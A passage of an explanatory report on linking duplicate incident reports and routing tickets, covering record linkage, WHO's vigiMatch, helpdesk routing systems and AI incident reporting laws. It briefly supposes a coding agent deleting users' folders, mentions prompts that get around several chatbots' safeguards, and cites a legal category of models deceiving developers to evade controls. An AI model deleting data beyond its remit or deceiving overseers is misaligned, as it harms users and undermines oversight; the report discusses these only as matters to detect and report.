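These scores would be lower in practice. The researchers generated one unrelated pair for each linked pair, and the reported accuracy is consistent with a test that had equal numbers of both. On that assumption, the text-only method wrongly linked about 28% of unrelated pairs and DiLink about 3%. RiskNet's test had more than 25 unrelated pairs for every true match. At that ratio, DiLink's precision would be about 55% and the text-only method's about 12%. The map would still help a great deal, but engineers would have to reject nearly half of DiLink's suggestions.

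F1 improved most on incidents within a single service, where it rose from 0.736 to 0.978. This is odd, because two incidents in one service have the same position on the map. Perhaps most of the unrelated incidents in the test came from other services, so being in the same service was already a strong sign that two incidents were related. If so, the test barely measures whether DiLink can tell apart two unrelated failures of one service. The test also excluded customer-reported incidents, which made up only 2.3% of the total.

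An AI incident database could use a similar map of which products run on which models. Suppose a coding assistant and a customer service chatbot from different companies both start giving strange answers on the same day. The articles would name different products and companies, and only someone who knew that both products used the same model would think to connect them. Companies don't always disclose which model they use, so a public map would have gaps.

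### Comparing fields when there are no system records

An editor who has only news articles can't use alerts, but the articles contain facts such as a date, a place and the name of a system. Record linkage compares these facts field by field. Statisticians developed it to find records of the same person in different files, even when a name is mistyped or the person has moved house. According to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), its most widely used form goes back to a 1969 paper by Fellegi and Sunter, who formalized an earlier method mathematically.

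Each field has two probabilities. The first, m, is the probability that the field agrees when two records really match. It is below 1 because records contain errors. The second, u, is the probability that the field agrees when the records don't match, which happens by coincidence. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to a free record linkage program, gives the weight of an agreement as

weight = log₂(m / u)

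If the two records disagree on the field, the weight is log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u)), which is normally negative. If either record has no value for the field, *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (2020) gives the field a weight of zero, so a missing value counts neither for nor against a match.

Suppose a program compares a new report about a warehouse robot accident with one existing incident. The probabilities below are invented.

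| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the event, within three days | 0.80 | 0.0125 | +6.0 | −2.3 |
| Place, same state | 0.96 | 0.03 | +5.0 | −4.6 |
| System, same product | 0.80 | 0.10 | +3.0 | −2.2 |

The program also needs a starting weight, because most incidents in a database have nothing to do with any given report. If the odds that a randomly chosen incident is the right one are 1 to 2,048, which is realistic for a database with about 2,000 incidents, the starting weight is log₂(1 / 2,048) = −11. The program adds up all the weights to get a total W and converts it into a probability:

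probability of a match = 2^W / (1 + 2^W)

If all three fields agree, W is −11 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 3, and the probability is 8/9.

| What the comparison shows | W | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Date, place and system agree | 3.0 | 89% |
| Date and place agree, system unknown | 0.0 | 50% |
| Date and place agree, system differs | −2.2 | 18% |
| Place and system agree, date differs | −5.3 | 2.5% |

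Even three agreements leave some doubt, because the starting odds of a match are low. If a false merge is nine times as bad as a missed match, the program needs a match probability above 90% to merge, so 89% isn't enough.

Fellegi and Sunter's method handles such cases with two thresholds, as *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains. Pairs above the upper threshold are links, pairs below the lower one are non-links, and a person reviews those in between. For any two chosen error rates, the rule sends the reviewer as few pairs as possible. With thresholds of 10% and 90%, an editor would review the first three cases in the table and the program would classify the fourth as a non-link.

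That rejection is correct if the new report is about a second accident in the same warehouse a year later, but wrong if the report is about a lawsuit over the first accident and the program used the article's publication date. The program has to compare the dates of the events, which someone has to extract from the text.

Adding the weights is valid only if the fields are independent, and in AI incidents they often aren't. If a robot taxi company operates in only one city, two unrelated reports about its cars will always agree on both the company and the city, and the program would count one coincidence as two pieces of evidence.

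The AIID could estimate m from its own archive by checking how often reports of the same incident agree on each field, and u by checking how often reports of different incidents do. RiskNet's classifier already compares categories and extracted details in a roughly similar way. Simple weights let an editor see why the program suggested a match, for example that the date and place agree but the system is unknown.

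### How the WHO finds duplicate reports about medicines

The World Health Organization (WHO) has used record linkage for reports of suspected side effects for more than a decade. Its database, VigiBase, contained 44 million reports in January 2026, from member organisations across 160 countries. A doctor, a patient and a drug company may all report the same case, and one database may pass its copy on to another. The reports have no patient names, so nobody can find duplicates by searching for a name.

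The program that searches for duplicates is called vigiMatch. In its latest evaluation, Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden tested a new version against the previous one (*A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, October 2026).

vigiMatch compares the patient's age and sex, the drugs, the reactions and the dates. A match on a rare drug counts for more than a match on paracetamol. Reports may also include a case number from an earlier database, but even these can mislead, because different countries may use the same number. In a preliminary check, only 76% of the pairs with matching numbers were real duplicates.

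The old version added up the weights. The new one multiplies each weight by a factor learned from known duplicates and non-duplicates, with separate factors for drugs and vaccines.

| | Precision | Recall on different test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, drugs | 41% | 24–53% |
| New version, drugs | 54% | 40–86% |
| New version, vaccines | 92% | 80–85% |

The vaccine figures exclude COVID-19 vaccines. Some of the recall figures are probably too high, because three of the test sets contain many pairs that a case number already connects.

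A precision of 54% is better than it sounds, because duplicates are extremely rare among all possible pairs. Barrett and colleagues fed random pairs of drug reports to the new version until it had flagged 100 of them, which took 20.5 billion pairs. A doctor judged 54 of the 100 to be duplicates. The other 46 were false alarms, or about two in every billion pairs. RiskNet had a false-positive rate of 3.1%, but its pairs came from a shortlist of similar reports and were much harder to tell apart.

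The old version's worst mistakes came from using worldwide statistics. It gave a high weight to any drug that was rare in the whole database, even if the drug was common in the country that sent the reports. In one African country with 19,042 reports, it flagged 42,933 pairs, and removing the suspected duplicates would have left only 13,363 reports. None of the 15 pairs the doctor checked was a duplicate. The new version, which uses each country's own statistics, flagged 409 pairs there, and 6 of the 15 the doctor checked were duplicates. In a European country, the two versions performed about equally well.

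A program that matches AI incident reports could make the same mistake. Few pairs of reports in a whole database agree on both "ChatGPT" and "lawyer", so the program might treat agreement on both as strong evidence of a match. But among reports of court filings with invented citations, many pairs agree on both even when they describe different incidents. The program should therefore calculate u, the probability that reports of different incidents agree, separately for each kind of incident.

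Two other features of vigiMatch would be useful here, the first being how it handles dates. The new version collects every start and end date in a report's fields, along with the dates in its free text, and gives partial credit for dates a few days apart. It ignores 1 January, because some organisations entered that date when they didn't know the month and day. An article about a lawsuit usually mentions the date of the accident, so this method could connect it with the first news reports.

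The second is a rule about which fields can establish a match. vigiMatch rejects a pair if the age, sex and dates together count against it, however well the drugs and reactions agree. Two patients can take the same drug and have the same reaction, just as two people can suffer the same harm from the same AI system. The AIID classes the AI cases as variants, not duplicates. A matching program for AI incidents could likewise reject a same-event match when the date, place and victims together count against it.

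After finding the pairs, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre groups them with the complete-link rule. The most complete report in each group becomes the main one, according to the Centre's *Deduplication through vigiMatch*. The Centre calls the results "suspected duplicates", and users of its analysis software can turn on the deduplicated view.

National authorities often know much more about a case than they share with VigiBase. Barrett and colleagues found that some confirmed duplicates had too little information in VigiBase for even a human expert to recognise them. No matching method can make up for details the database never received, and public AI incident databases have a similar problem.

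### What could replace alerts for AI failures

Cloud alerts respond to measurements. Kuang and colleagues give the example of an alert triggered when more than 100 requests fail within 60 seconds. When a chatbot invents a court case, the request still succeeds and the answer arrives on time, so it doesn't count as a failure in this sense.

Monitors seem to detect a smaller share of ordinary service incidents when generative AI is involved. They reported 97.7% of incidents in the five Microsoft product groups that DiLink covers, but at most 61.7% in the analysis of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite. They probably report an even smaller share of AI incidents as the AIID defines them, which must involve harm.

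Other records could connect reports about AI systems, though. The most promising are the model version, the conversation transcript, the tool-call log (a record of an AI agent's actions, such as the commands it ran) and the date the company introduced each change.

| Record | What it could connect | What outsiders usually have | What the company may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Failures of one model in different products | The product name, sometimes the model name | The exact version and settings |
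| Transcript | Two accounts of one conversation, or similar requests with similar errors | Excerpts that a user, journalist or court published | The full conversation, if the company keeps it |
| Tool-call log | Different kinds of damage from the same wrong action | Rarely anything | The full sequence of actions, if the company runs the agent |
| Deployment dates | Failures that began after the same change | Announced release dates | Gradual introductions and unannounced changes |

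For example, suppose a company updates its coding agent, and within three days a photographer loses an archive, an online shop goes offline and a researcher's results disappear. An editor would see three unrelated articles that mention the same product. The tool-call logs might show that each time the agent misread the same error message and deleted a folder. The company could group the reports much as iPACK groups tickets, using logged actions instead of alerts.

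The AIID's editors can't match reports this way with the fields they fill in. A product name, for example, can stay the same through many model versions, so it is weak evidence of a shared fault. The US road safety regulator's crash forms have a field for the software version, but the entry may be confidential.

The developer doesn't have all the records either. If a law firm runs a downloadable model on its own servers, the transcripts are on those servers. If a shop builds a chatbot on another company's model, the shop may have the customer's complaint while the model's provider has part of the technical record. Cloud providers also have records split between teams, but they can usually make all teams use one incident system.

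### What standard flaw reports would add

People who report AI problems could provide some of this information if the forms asked for it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the AIID. Developers told them that fixing a problem requires knowing the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, which can affect which laws apply. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, has several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text field.

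The forms also vary in length, from seven fields for one of OpenAI's to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Longpre and colleagues count 9 kinds of information covered by the AIID's form, 21 by the OECD's and 22 by FLARE-AI, the form they propose. FLARE-AI shows between 17 and 30 fields, depending on earlier answers, and only six are compulsory.

FLARE-AI produces a standard report that software can read, so a program could compare versions and access routes directly instead of extracting them from prose. The reporter can send the report to several developers and databases at once, which creates copies. Many of VigiBase's duplicates arise this way. The copies would be easy to match if they all kept the same report number, but FLARE-AI could add to the duplicate problem if each recipient replaced that number with its own.

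Reporters may leave optional fields empty. Longpre and colleagues found in consultations with 49 experts that people who report flaws want short forms, while recipients want detail. Many users also don't know which model version they are using. An empty version field has a weight of zero in record linkage, so adding the field would often not improve matching. A "report a problem" button inside the product could fill in the version automatically and, if the user agrees, include a reference to the transcript. That would probably improve matching more than another question on a form.

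A standard form also wouldn't change most of the reports the AIID receives. A journalist who writes about a harmful chatbot doesn't fill in a flaw report, and the article may not name the product. The database would benefit mainly if developers or affected users added a structured report to an incident that an editor had already created from the news.

### Is there one fault to find?

All this assumes that two AI failures can share a cause the way two tickets can. Critics could object that AI models are too different from ordinary software. An engineer can find the broken clean-up job that filled the disk, repair it and see whether the disk fills up again. But a chatbot may answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next without any change to the model, and usually nobody can identify a faulty part.

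The objection doesn't affect same-event matches. Two articles about one conversation describe the same event even if no one understands why the chatbot answered as it did. A matching transcript, or a matching date and place, can be enough to link them.

The objection is partly right for same-fault matches. A shared model version is poor evidence of a shared fault when nearly everyone uses that version. If 80% of unrelated reports about a chatbot involve its current version, a match on that version has a weight of at most log₂(1 / 0.8), or about 0.3. A match on a version that appears in only 2% of those reports could have a weight of up to 5.6. Two failures of the same model can also have different causes, such as a misleading web page and a badly written instruction.

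Conversely, what Longpre and colleagues call universal flaws can affect many general-purpose AI systems at once. For example, the same prompt might get around the safeguards of several companies' chatbots. A program that matched reports only if they named the same system would never connect the reports about different chatbots.

But even when outputs vary, repeating a request many times can reveal a common cause. Suppose a harmful answer occurs in 1 of 1,000 attempts before an update and in 1 of 20 afterwards. With 100 attempts, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer is about 10% on the old version and over 99% on the new one. If the requests from two incidents both show this jump, the update is a likely cause of both, even if nobody knows what changed inside the model. A single attempt would show little, because even the new version gives a harmless answer 19 times out of 20.

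Such a test needs the original transcript and access to both versions, so outsiders often cannot run it once the developer has withdrawn the old one. The developer can run it, but may not want to show that many incidents have one cause.

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow an AI system to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. This definition doesn't require a known defect, so two reports can describe the same flaw before anyone has explained it. A useful report would name the circumstances, for example that the agent deletes a folder after a particular error message, so that the flaw isn't as broad as "language models make things up".

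Cloud engineers also link incidents without always knowing the cause. DiLink was trained on links that engineers made by hand under time pressure, and its developers acknowledge that some links are probably missing or wrong. An AI incident database could similarly record a suspected common cause without merging the incidents, and note whether the evidence is a shared version, similar logs or a repeated test. If the AI developer later publishes an investigation, an editor can confirm or remove the link.

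## Routing a ticket or report to the people who can act

Once the Outlook complaint and the disk alert have been linked, the tickets still have to reach someone who can log in to the mail server and free some disk space. Service desks call this routing. They have to decide which group gets a ticket first, and where to transfer it if that group can't solve the problem. The transfer decision can use more evidence, because at least one group has already examined the ticket and ruled something out.

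### Sorting text into resolver groups

The simplest method treats the first assignment as text classification. A program learns from closed tickets, with the text as the input and the group that solved the problem as the correct answer. For a new ticket, it calculates a confidence score for each group and picks the group with the highest score.

*Cognitive system to achieve human-level accuracy in automated assignment* (Mandal, Malhotra and colleagues, 2018) describes an IBM system that sorted more than 40,000 helpdesk emails a month for three service providers. The system combines two classifiers with hand-written rules. If the confidence score is too low, it sends the email to a queue where a person assigns it.

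The researchers tested the system on three archives with 70, 403 and 428 resolver groups. On the largest, with 712,320 emails, it assigned 95.5% of emails automatically and chose the right group for 92.1% of those. On the other two, it assigned 97.8% and 93.3% automatically, and 92.7% and 88.7% of those assignments were correct. According to the companies' logs, human dispatchers were right about 85% of the time.

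This comparison favours the software, which could skip emails when its confidence was low. But on the largest archive, it would keep its advantage even if people misrouted every email it skipped. Of 10,000 such emails, it would assign 9,550 and get about 8,800 right, so about 88% of all the emails would still reach the right group. On the archive with 403 groups, people would have to route about a third of the skipped emails correctly to match the 85%.

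Rare groups were a bigger problem. More than 80% of the groups accounted for less than 5% of the emails, and including these groups in the training data made the classifier worse. Mandal and colleagues left them out and wrote rules for them. Rules also handle groups that the company has just reorganised and standard forms that several groups share. A classifier tends to learn the layout of a shared form rather than what the user typed into it.

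A fairly simple classifier did better than the deep neural networks. It was a linear support vector machine, which weighs individual words and word pairs. It trained on the largest archive in about 17 minutes and got 86.3% right on its own. The best deep neural network took eight days and got 83.5% right.

Simple methods can still route tickets more accurately than a large language model. In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), a TF-IDF baseline routed 88% of 200 IT tickets correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1, given a written prompt, routed between 36% and 41% correctly. On a second set of tickets, the baseline got 50% right and GPT-4.1 at most 32.5%. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a current one would probably do better. But routing takes more than understanding the ticket. An expired password might belong to desktop support or to the accounts team, depending on how the company has divided the work,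 and that information isn't in the ticket.

Language models route tickets well once they have learned from past tickets which team handles what. Trabelsi and Uzunalioglu trained a version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, on telecom tickets from an archive of 299,495. It chose among ten teams and an "other" category and was right 80.3% of the time. BERT, a much smaller and older model, reached 79.6% after similar training. The remaining errors probably come mostly from tickets that don't contain enough information or from teams whose responsibilities overlap.

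### Matching a ticket to a profile of each group

A classifier can only route tickets to groups that were in its training data. The alternative is to build a profile of each group, usually from tickets it has solved before, and measure how well the new ticket fits each profile. Routing then becomes a search problem in which the new ticket is the query, the group profiles are the documents, and BM25 or embeddings can rank them.

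Han and Sun, in *DeepRouting*, represent each group by 100 of its solved tickets and calculate

score = α × text similarity + (1 − α) × network similarity

The text similarity compares the new ticket with the group's solved tickets. The network similarity compares the new ticket with an embedding of the group that reflects which other groups exchange tickets with it. The constant α sets the balance between the two similarities, and Han and Sun choose it by trying values on tickets set aside for this purpose. In their experiments, text similarity mattered more than network similarity.

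A profile can also be a written description of what a team does. This is useful for a new team that hasn't solved any tickets yet.

### Learning from past transfers

When a group can't solve a ticket, the archive shows where similar tickets went next. Suppose the Outlook complaint in the mail outage goes to desktop support, which finds nothing wrong with the employee's computer. Suppose also that the archive contains 100 earlier tickets that desktop support forwarded to other groups.

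| Path after desktop support | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Mail servers (solved) | 30 |
| Network (solved) | 10 |
| Network, then mail servers (solved) | 30 |
| Network, then firewall (solved) | 10 |
| Accounts (solved) | 20 |

The simplest transfer model looks only at the current group. Desktop support sent 50 of its 100 tickets to the network team, so

P(network | desktop support) = 50 / 100 = 0.5

The corresponding figures are 0.3 for the mail servers and 0.2 for accounts. The model recommends the network team, which finds nothing wrong either.

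Now suppose the network team has passed on 200 tickets from all sources, 120 of them to the firewall team and 80 to the mail server team. The same model recommends the firewall team, with a probability of 0.6. But 40 of those 200 tickets had come from desktop support, and 30 of the 40 went on to the mail servers:

P(mail servers | desktop support, network) = 30 / 40 = 0.75

Considering a ticket's whole path between teams changes the recommendation to the right team. Han and Sun trace this idea to Shao and colleagues, who found that it shortened the average path.

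Skipping the network team would have been better still. Of the 100 tickets, 60 ended with the mail server team, although only 30 went there directly. Han and colleagues' unified model therefore links every group that handled a ticket to the group that finally solved it. A direct transfer counts as 1, and the weight halves with each extra step. In the example, the mail server team gets 30 × 1 + 30 × 0.5 = 45 points, the accounts team 20, the network team 10 and the firewall team 5, so the mail server team is now the first recommendation.

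Transfer models need a lot of history. Han and colleagues' network had 3,390 groups, so about 11.5 million transfers between groups were possible. Only 44,719 of these, or 0.4%, had ever occurred, and any particular sequence of three groups is rarer still. The models can also reproduce poor routing. If desktop support sends tickets to the network team mainly because it always has, a model that predicts the next step will keep recommending that transfer.

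### One model for both decisions

Han and colleagues use the same model for first assignments and transfers, treating a new ticket as one with an empty transfer path. The model chooses a product area by a vote among the 100 most similar past tickets, then adds the ten most closely connected areas. The groups in these areas make up fewer than 40% of all groups but include the right one more than 90% of the time. A second program ranks these groups using the ticket's text, each group's history, the fit between the two, and past transfers. A person makes the final choice from the ranked list, so the system doesn't need a separate rule for low confidence.

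In the test, the right group ranked first for 79% of tickets that the first group had originally solved and for 67% to 70% of tickets that had passed through two to four groups. It ranked in the top three for about 94% of all test tickets.

These figures are higher than the program would achieve in everyday use, because it ranked only 50 candidates per ticket and the right one was always included. In practice it would have to rank many more, and in up to one case in ten the right group wouldn't be among them.

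In the test, the measures of fit between ticket and group mattered much more than the transfer history. Without the fit measures, the share ranked first fell from 79% to 29% for the easiest tickets and to around 10% for the others. Without the transfer history, it fell by no more than about five percentage points, and it rose slightly for tickets with four groups. Past transfers seem to help modestly once a model has the text.

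### Looking for more evidence before choosing

Sometimes no method can route a ticket from its text because the text is too vague. Yu, Fang and colleagues, in *Triangle*, describe a system from 2025 that investigates first. It works roughly like this:

1. A language model rewrites the incident in the vocabulary of the company's teams and extracts the location of the failure, the symptoms and the skills needed.
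2. The system selects candidate teams. Some handled similar incidents in the past, and others have written responsibilities that fit.
3. For each candidate team, an AI agent searches that team's monitoring logs and adds a summary of anything relevant.
4. The agents vote. A team with more than half of the votes gets the incident. Otherwise the system drops these candidates and picks new ones with the help of the added evidence, for up to five rounds.

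The researchers tested Triangle on three months of incidents from a large cloud provider with hundreds of engineering teams. DeepCT, the best earlier method, had the advantage of using notes that human engineers wrote during the original investigation.

| Assignments allowed | Triangle | DeepCT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 43.4% |
| 2 | 70.4% | 54.6% |
| 3 | 80.5% | 60.4% |
| 4 | 86.0% | 64.4% |
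| 5 | 91.7% | 67.6% |

If these are running totals, each further attempt found the right team for roughly a third of the incidents that were still with the wrong team. The log searches account for much of this improvement. Without them, Triangle reached only 65.8% after five assignments, barely more than the 61.7% it had after three.

In daily use, the first assignment was right for 64% to 97% of incidents, depending on the team. The team with 64% received mostly template messages from monitoring tools, with little context. The time until the right team started work fell by 18% to 91% compared with the previous three months. Other changes may have contributed to this drop, and the six services compared may be easier than the average across hundreds of services.

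In a simpler version, each team has one agent that decides only whether an incident belongs to that team. Microsoft's *Optimizing incident management with AIOps using the Triangle system* explains that the agent bases this decision on past incidents and the team's troubleshooting guides. If the agent accepts the incident, an engineer reviews it. If the agent rejects it, the agent can send it back, transfer it to a team named in the guides, or leave it in the queue for an engineer. Six Azure teams were using this system in January 2025, and Microsoft put the agents' accuracy at 90%. That figure isn't comparable with the 54.7%, because deciding whether an incident belongs to one team is easier than choosing between hundreds of teams.

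Engineers also want to know why they received an incident. *Intelligent Triage Interpretable Incident Triage Workflow using LLM Extracted Triage* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract explicit triage rules, so that each assignment comes with a justification. The system had run in Azure for more than six months by then.

| System | Choices in the test | Right on first choice | When unsure |
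|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | Up to 428 groups | 89–93% of emails assigned automatically | A person assigns the email |
| Han and colleagues | 50 candidates out of 3,390 groups | 67–79% | A person picks from a ranked list |
| Trabelsi and Uzunalioglu | Ten teams and "other" | 80% | The model can offer its two most likely teams |
| Yu and colleagues | Hundreds of teams | 55% | The system gathers evidence and tries again |

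### Copying the assignee from a matching ticket

A duplicate match can make routing unnecessary. If a new ticket matches an open one, it can go to the group already working on the problem. If it matches a closed one, it can go to the group that solved it.

Similar past tickets can help route a new one even if they aren't duplicates. Trabelsi and Uzunalioglu retrieved the ten most similar past tickets for each new one and chose the team that appeared most often among them. With an embedding model that had no extra training, this method picked the right team 67.1% of the time. The same model almost never found a ticket with the same fault, even in its first 1,000 results, but tickets about different faults in the same product often belong to the same team. With an embedding model trained on both fault analyses and team labels, the method picked the right team 78.6% of the time, less than two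 percentage points below the trained language model.

Copying the team from a single match is riskier than taking a vote among several, especially during an outage. If the program matches ticket A, the Outlook complaint, to ticket P, the old complaint about the expired password, it sends ticket A to the accounts team. Over the next hour, 39 more employees report that Outlook is stuck. Their tickets match ticket A very closely, so the program sends them all to the accounts team too.

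Suppose routing is right 80% of the time. If the program routes the 40 tickets independently, about eight go to the wrong place, but the mail server team almost certainly gets some of the others and starts work. If the program sends all 40 wherever it sent the first, the average number sent to the wrong place is still eight, but there is a 20% chance that all 40 go to the wrong place and the mail server team gets none.

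Grouping makes a routing mistake easier to correct. If the accounts team recognises the mistake and the tickets are still linked, one transfer moves all 40 of them, whereas eight scattered tickets need eight transfers. A desk can keep this advantage and reduce the risk by checking the group again as it grows. The program could choose a team for every tenth ticket using only that ticket's text, and alert a dispatcher when that team differs from the group's current owner. TickIt, which uses matches to avoid alerting engineers twice about one problem, would benefit from a similar check.

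### Who can act on an AI incident report

An AI incident report has several possible recipients, and each can do something the others can't.

| Recipient | What it can do | What it usually can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Database editor | Add the event to the public record, link related reports, correct mistakes | Repair the system or make anyone answer questions |
| Developer | Examine the model and its logs, change or withdraw it, warn customers | Control how each customer uses it |
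| Deployer | Switch the system off, change how staff use it, contact the people affected | Change the underlying model |
| Regulator | Investigate, demand documents, impose penalties or order changes | Act outside its legal powers or its territory |
| Security team | Close a vulnerability, block an attacker, warn other organisations | Compensate victims or decide whether the product is acceptable |

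In the warehouse accident, different parties could do different things. Amazon, as the deployer, could stop the machine or move the bear repellent to another shelf. The federal workplace safety regulator could investigate, and did. The machine's unidentified maker might have been able to change the gripper, but nobody outside could have sent it a report. The AIID's editors could only record what had happened.

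A matching program could copy recipients from an earlier report, but how many it can copy depends on the kind of match. For a same-event match, it can copy all the recipients, and the new report may only add details. For a variant, the developer is the same, but the deployer and regulator may differ. For example, if a chatbot invents citations for a lawyer in Texas and another in Ontario, both reports could go to the chatbot's developer, but each court and professional body needs only the report on its own case. Two reports that merely share a topic may have no recipients in common.

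A wrong match also does more damage with AI incident reports than on a service desk. If a program files the report of a second accident under the first, the regulator responsible for the second may never hear about it. And if a report contains medical details or a private conversation, sending it to the wrong company discloses that information to strangers.

### Legal reporting duties in December 2026

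Some reports have recipients fixed by law. These duties fall on companies, so forwarding a news article to a regulator doesn't fulfil them.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the broadest of these rules, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened. The provider generally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 if someone has died, and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority.

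The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the European Parliament adopted the amending law in June and argues that the delay mostly gives the EU more time. Standalone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, now have until 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The deadline for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules is August 2028. The European Parliament, in its timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), also expects the Act to take full effect in 2028.

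Article 73 is separate from the technical requirements for high-risk systems, so its formal start date may not have moved. But it applies only to those systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the rules that define and govern them apply.

A different duty already covers the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

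California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it covers developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

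- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The public can report such incidents to the same office. The reports are confidential, but the office has to publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

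| Duty | Who reports | Who receives the report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | Probably little practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Applies since August 2025 |
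| California SB 53 | Frontier model developers | Office of Emergency Services | In effect since January 2026 |
| US crash reporting order | Companies with automated driving or driver assistance systems | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Applies to certain crashes |

Most of the incidents in the AIID would fall outside all four definitions. Examples include a deepfake scam, an invented court citation and the punctured can of bear repellent, at least as the AIID usually records such incidents. A workplace safety agency investigated the warehouse accident, and its authority to do so didn't depend on whether AI was involved. A tool that routes AI incident reports would therefore need information on the remits of many ordinary regulators, such as those for workplaces, medicines and consumer products, as well as on the new AI laws.

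### Several recipients and no recorded solution

A ticket has one owner at a time, a condition Han and Sun include in their definition of routing. This suits a service desk, where two teams working separately on one server could undo each other's changes. An AI incident report often needs to reach several recipients at once. If the regulator and the deployer had to wait for the developer to finish with the report, a legal deadline could pass and the deployer might keep using a dangerous system.

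A classifier built for tickets works badly when a report should go to several recipients, because it normally divides a total probability of 1 among the possible groups. If a report should go to the developer, the deployer and a regulator, the program might give them 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. None of these reaches a threshold of 0.8, so the report ends up in the manual queue even though the program has identified all three recipients. The solution is to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each recipient, which might give probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. Each recipient can also have its own threshold. The regulator's should be lower than the developer's, provided the report contains nothing private, because an unnecessary email wastes a few minutes of the developer's time, while failing to notify the regulator may do much more harm.

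Sending a report to several recipients also changes how routing should be evaluated. If the right recipients are the developer, the deployer and a regulator, and the program picks the developer, the deployer and a security team, exact-match scoring would give it zero. Precision and recall would both be two thirds, which reflects the partly correct result more fairly.

The lack of training data is harder to solve. All the classifiers and transfer models above learn from the names of the groups that solved past tickets. AI incident records have no field for who solved the problem, and in many cases there would be nothing to enter. For example, a victim of a deepfake scam may never get the money back, and the scammer may never be found. Editors could record which organisations received a report, which of them replied and what they did. This would produce some labels over time, although a company's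 silence doesn't prove that it was the wrong recipient.

Recipients can also refuse an AI incident report. On a service desk, all groups work for the same organisation or under contract to it, and a manager can settle a dispute about who owns a ticket. An AI incident may involve a developer in California, a hospital in France and a regulator in Brussels, and no one has that authority over all three. A transfer model trained on their behaviour might learn which organisations tend to pass reports on, and send reports to those most likely to accept them, even if others are better able to act.

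For public databases, the rules and written profiles look more useful than the trained classifiers. Mandal and colleagues wrote rules for groups with too few tickets to learn from, and nearly every recipient of AI incident reports has too few reports to learn from. Legal duties are also close to rules already, since they depend on the type of company, the system, the place and the harm. Regulators publish descriptions of their responsibilities, and a language model could match reports to these much as Triangle matches incidents to team documents. An editor would have to check the matches, because the descriptions are often open to interpretation.

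### Inside a developer's own queue

The objections are weaker inside a company, which can run its own queue like a service desk, assigning each report an owner and recording its solution.

The best documented example comes from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of incidents between June 2020 and February 2024 in services such as Azure OpenAI. Microsoft handled them in its ordinary incident management system, using the same detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation steps as for any other cloud service.

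Routing worked fairly well. Transfers were needed for 9.3% of incidents detected by a monitor and 14.3% of those reported by a person. Chen and colleagues emphasise this difference, though it is only about five percentage points. Monitor-detected incidents are easier to route because the alert's title often names the failing service. Generative AI incidents took 72% longer to mitigate on average than others, and they took longer for every type of fix, so misrouting can explain only part of the delay.

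The symptoms of an AI failure often don't show which team should handle it. Chen and colleagues found that faulty graphics processors can make a chatbot produce gibberish, even though that seems like a problem for the people who trained it. Other possible causes of bad output include a wrong setting, a bug in the code and a customer's misuse of the service. A router that had only the user's complaint would lack the information to identify the cause, while one that searched the logs first, like Triangle, might find the hardware error.

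*SiriusHelper* (2026) describes a queue specifically for the failures of an AI assistant, which helps users of a big data platform. When the assistant doesn't solve a user's problem, the case becomes a ticket, and the operators want to know which of nine common causes was responsible, such as missing knowledge. Each cause has an owner who can improve that part of the system. The program looks at the actions that finally solved the user's problem, such as granting a permission, and applies Bayes' rule:

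P(cause | actions) = P(cause) × P(action 1 | cause) × P(action 2 | cause) × … / (the same product, summed over all causes)

In the paper's example, one cause is responsible for 30% of tickets, and the three observed actions have probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.25 given that cause. The product is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.018. The ticket goes to an owner automatically only if one cause has a probability above 0.8; otherwise a person decides. For this cause to exceed 0.8, the products for the other eight causes would have to add up to less than 0.0045. The formula assumes that the actions are independent once the cause is known, which is convenient but often untrue, so the probabilities may overstate how certain the cause is.

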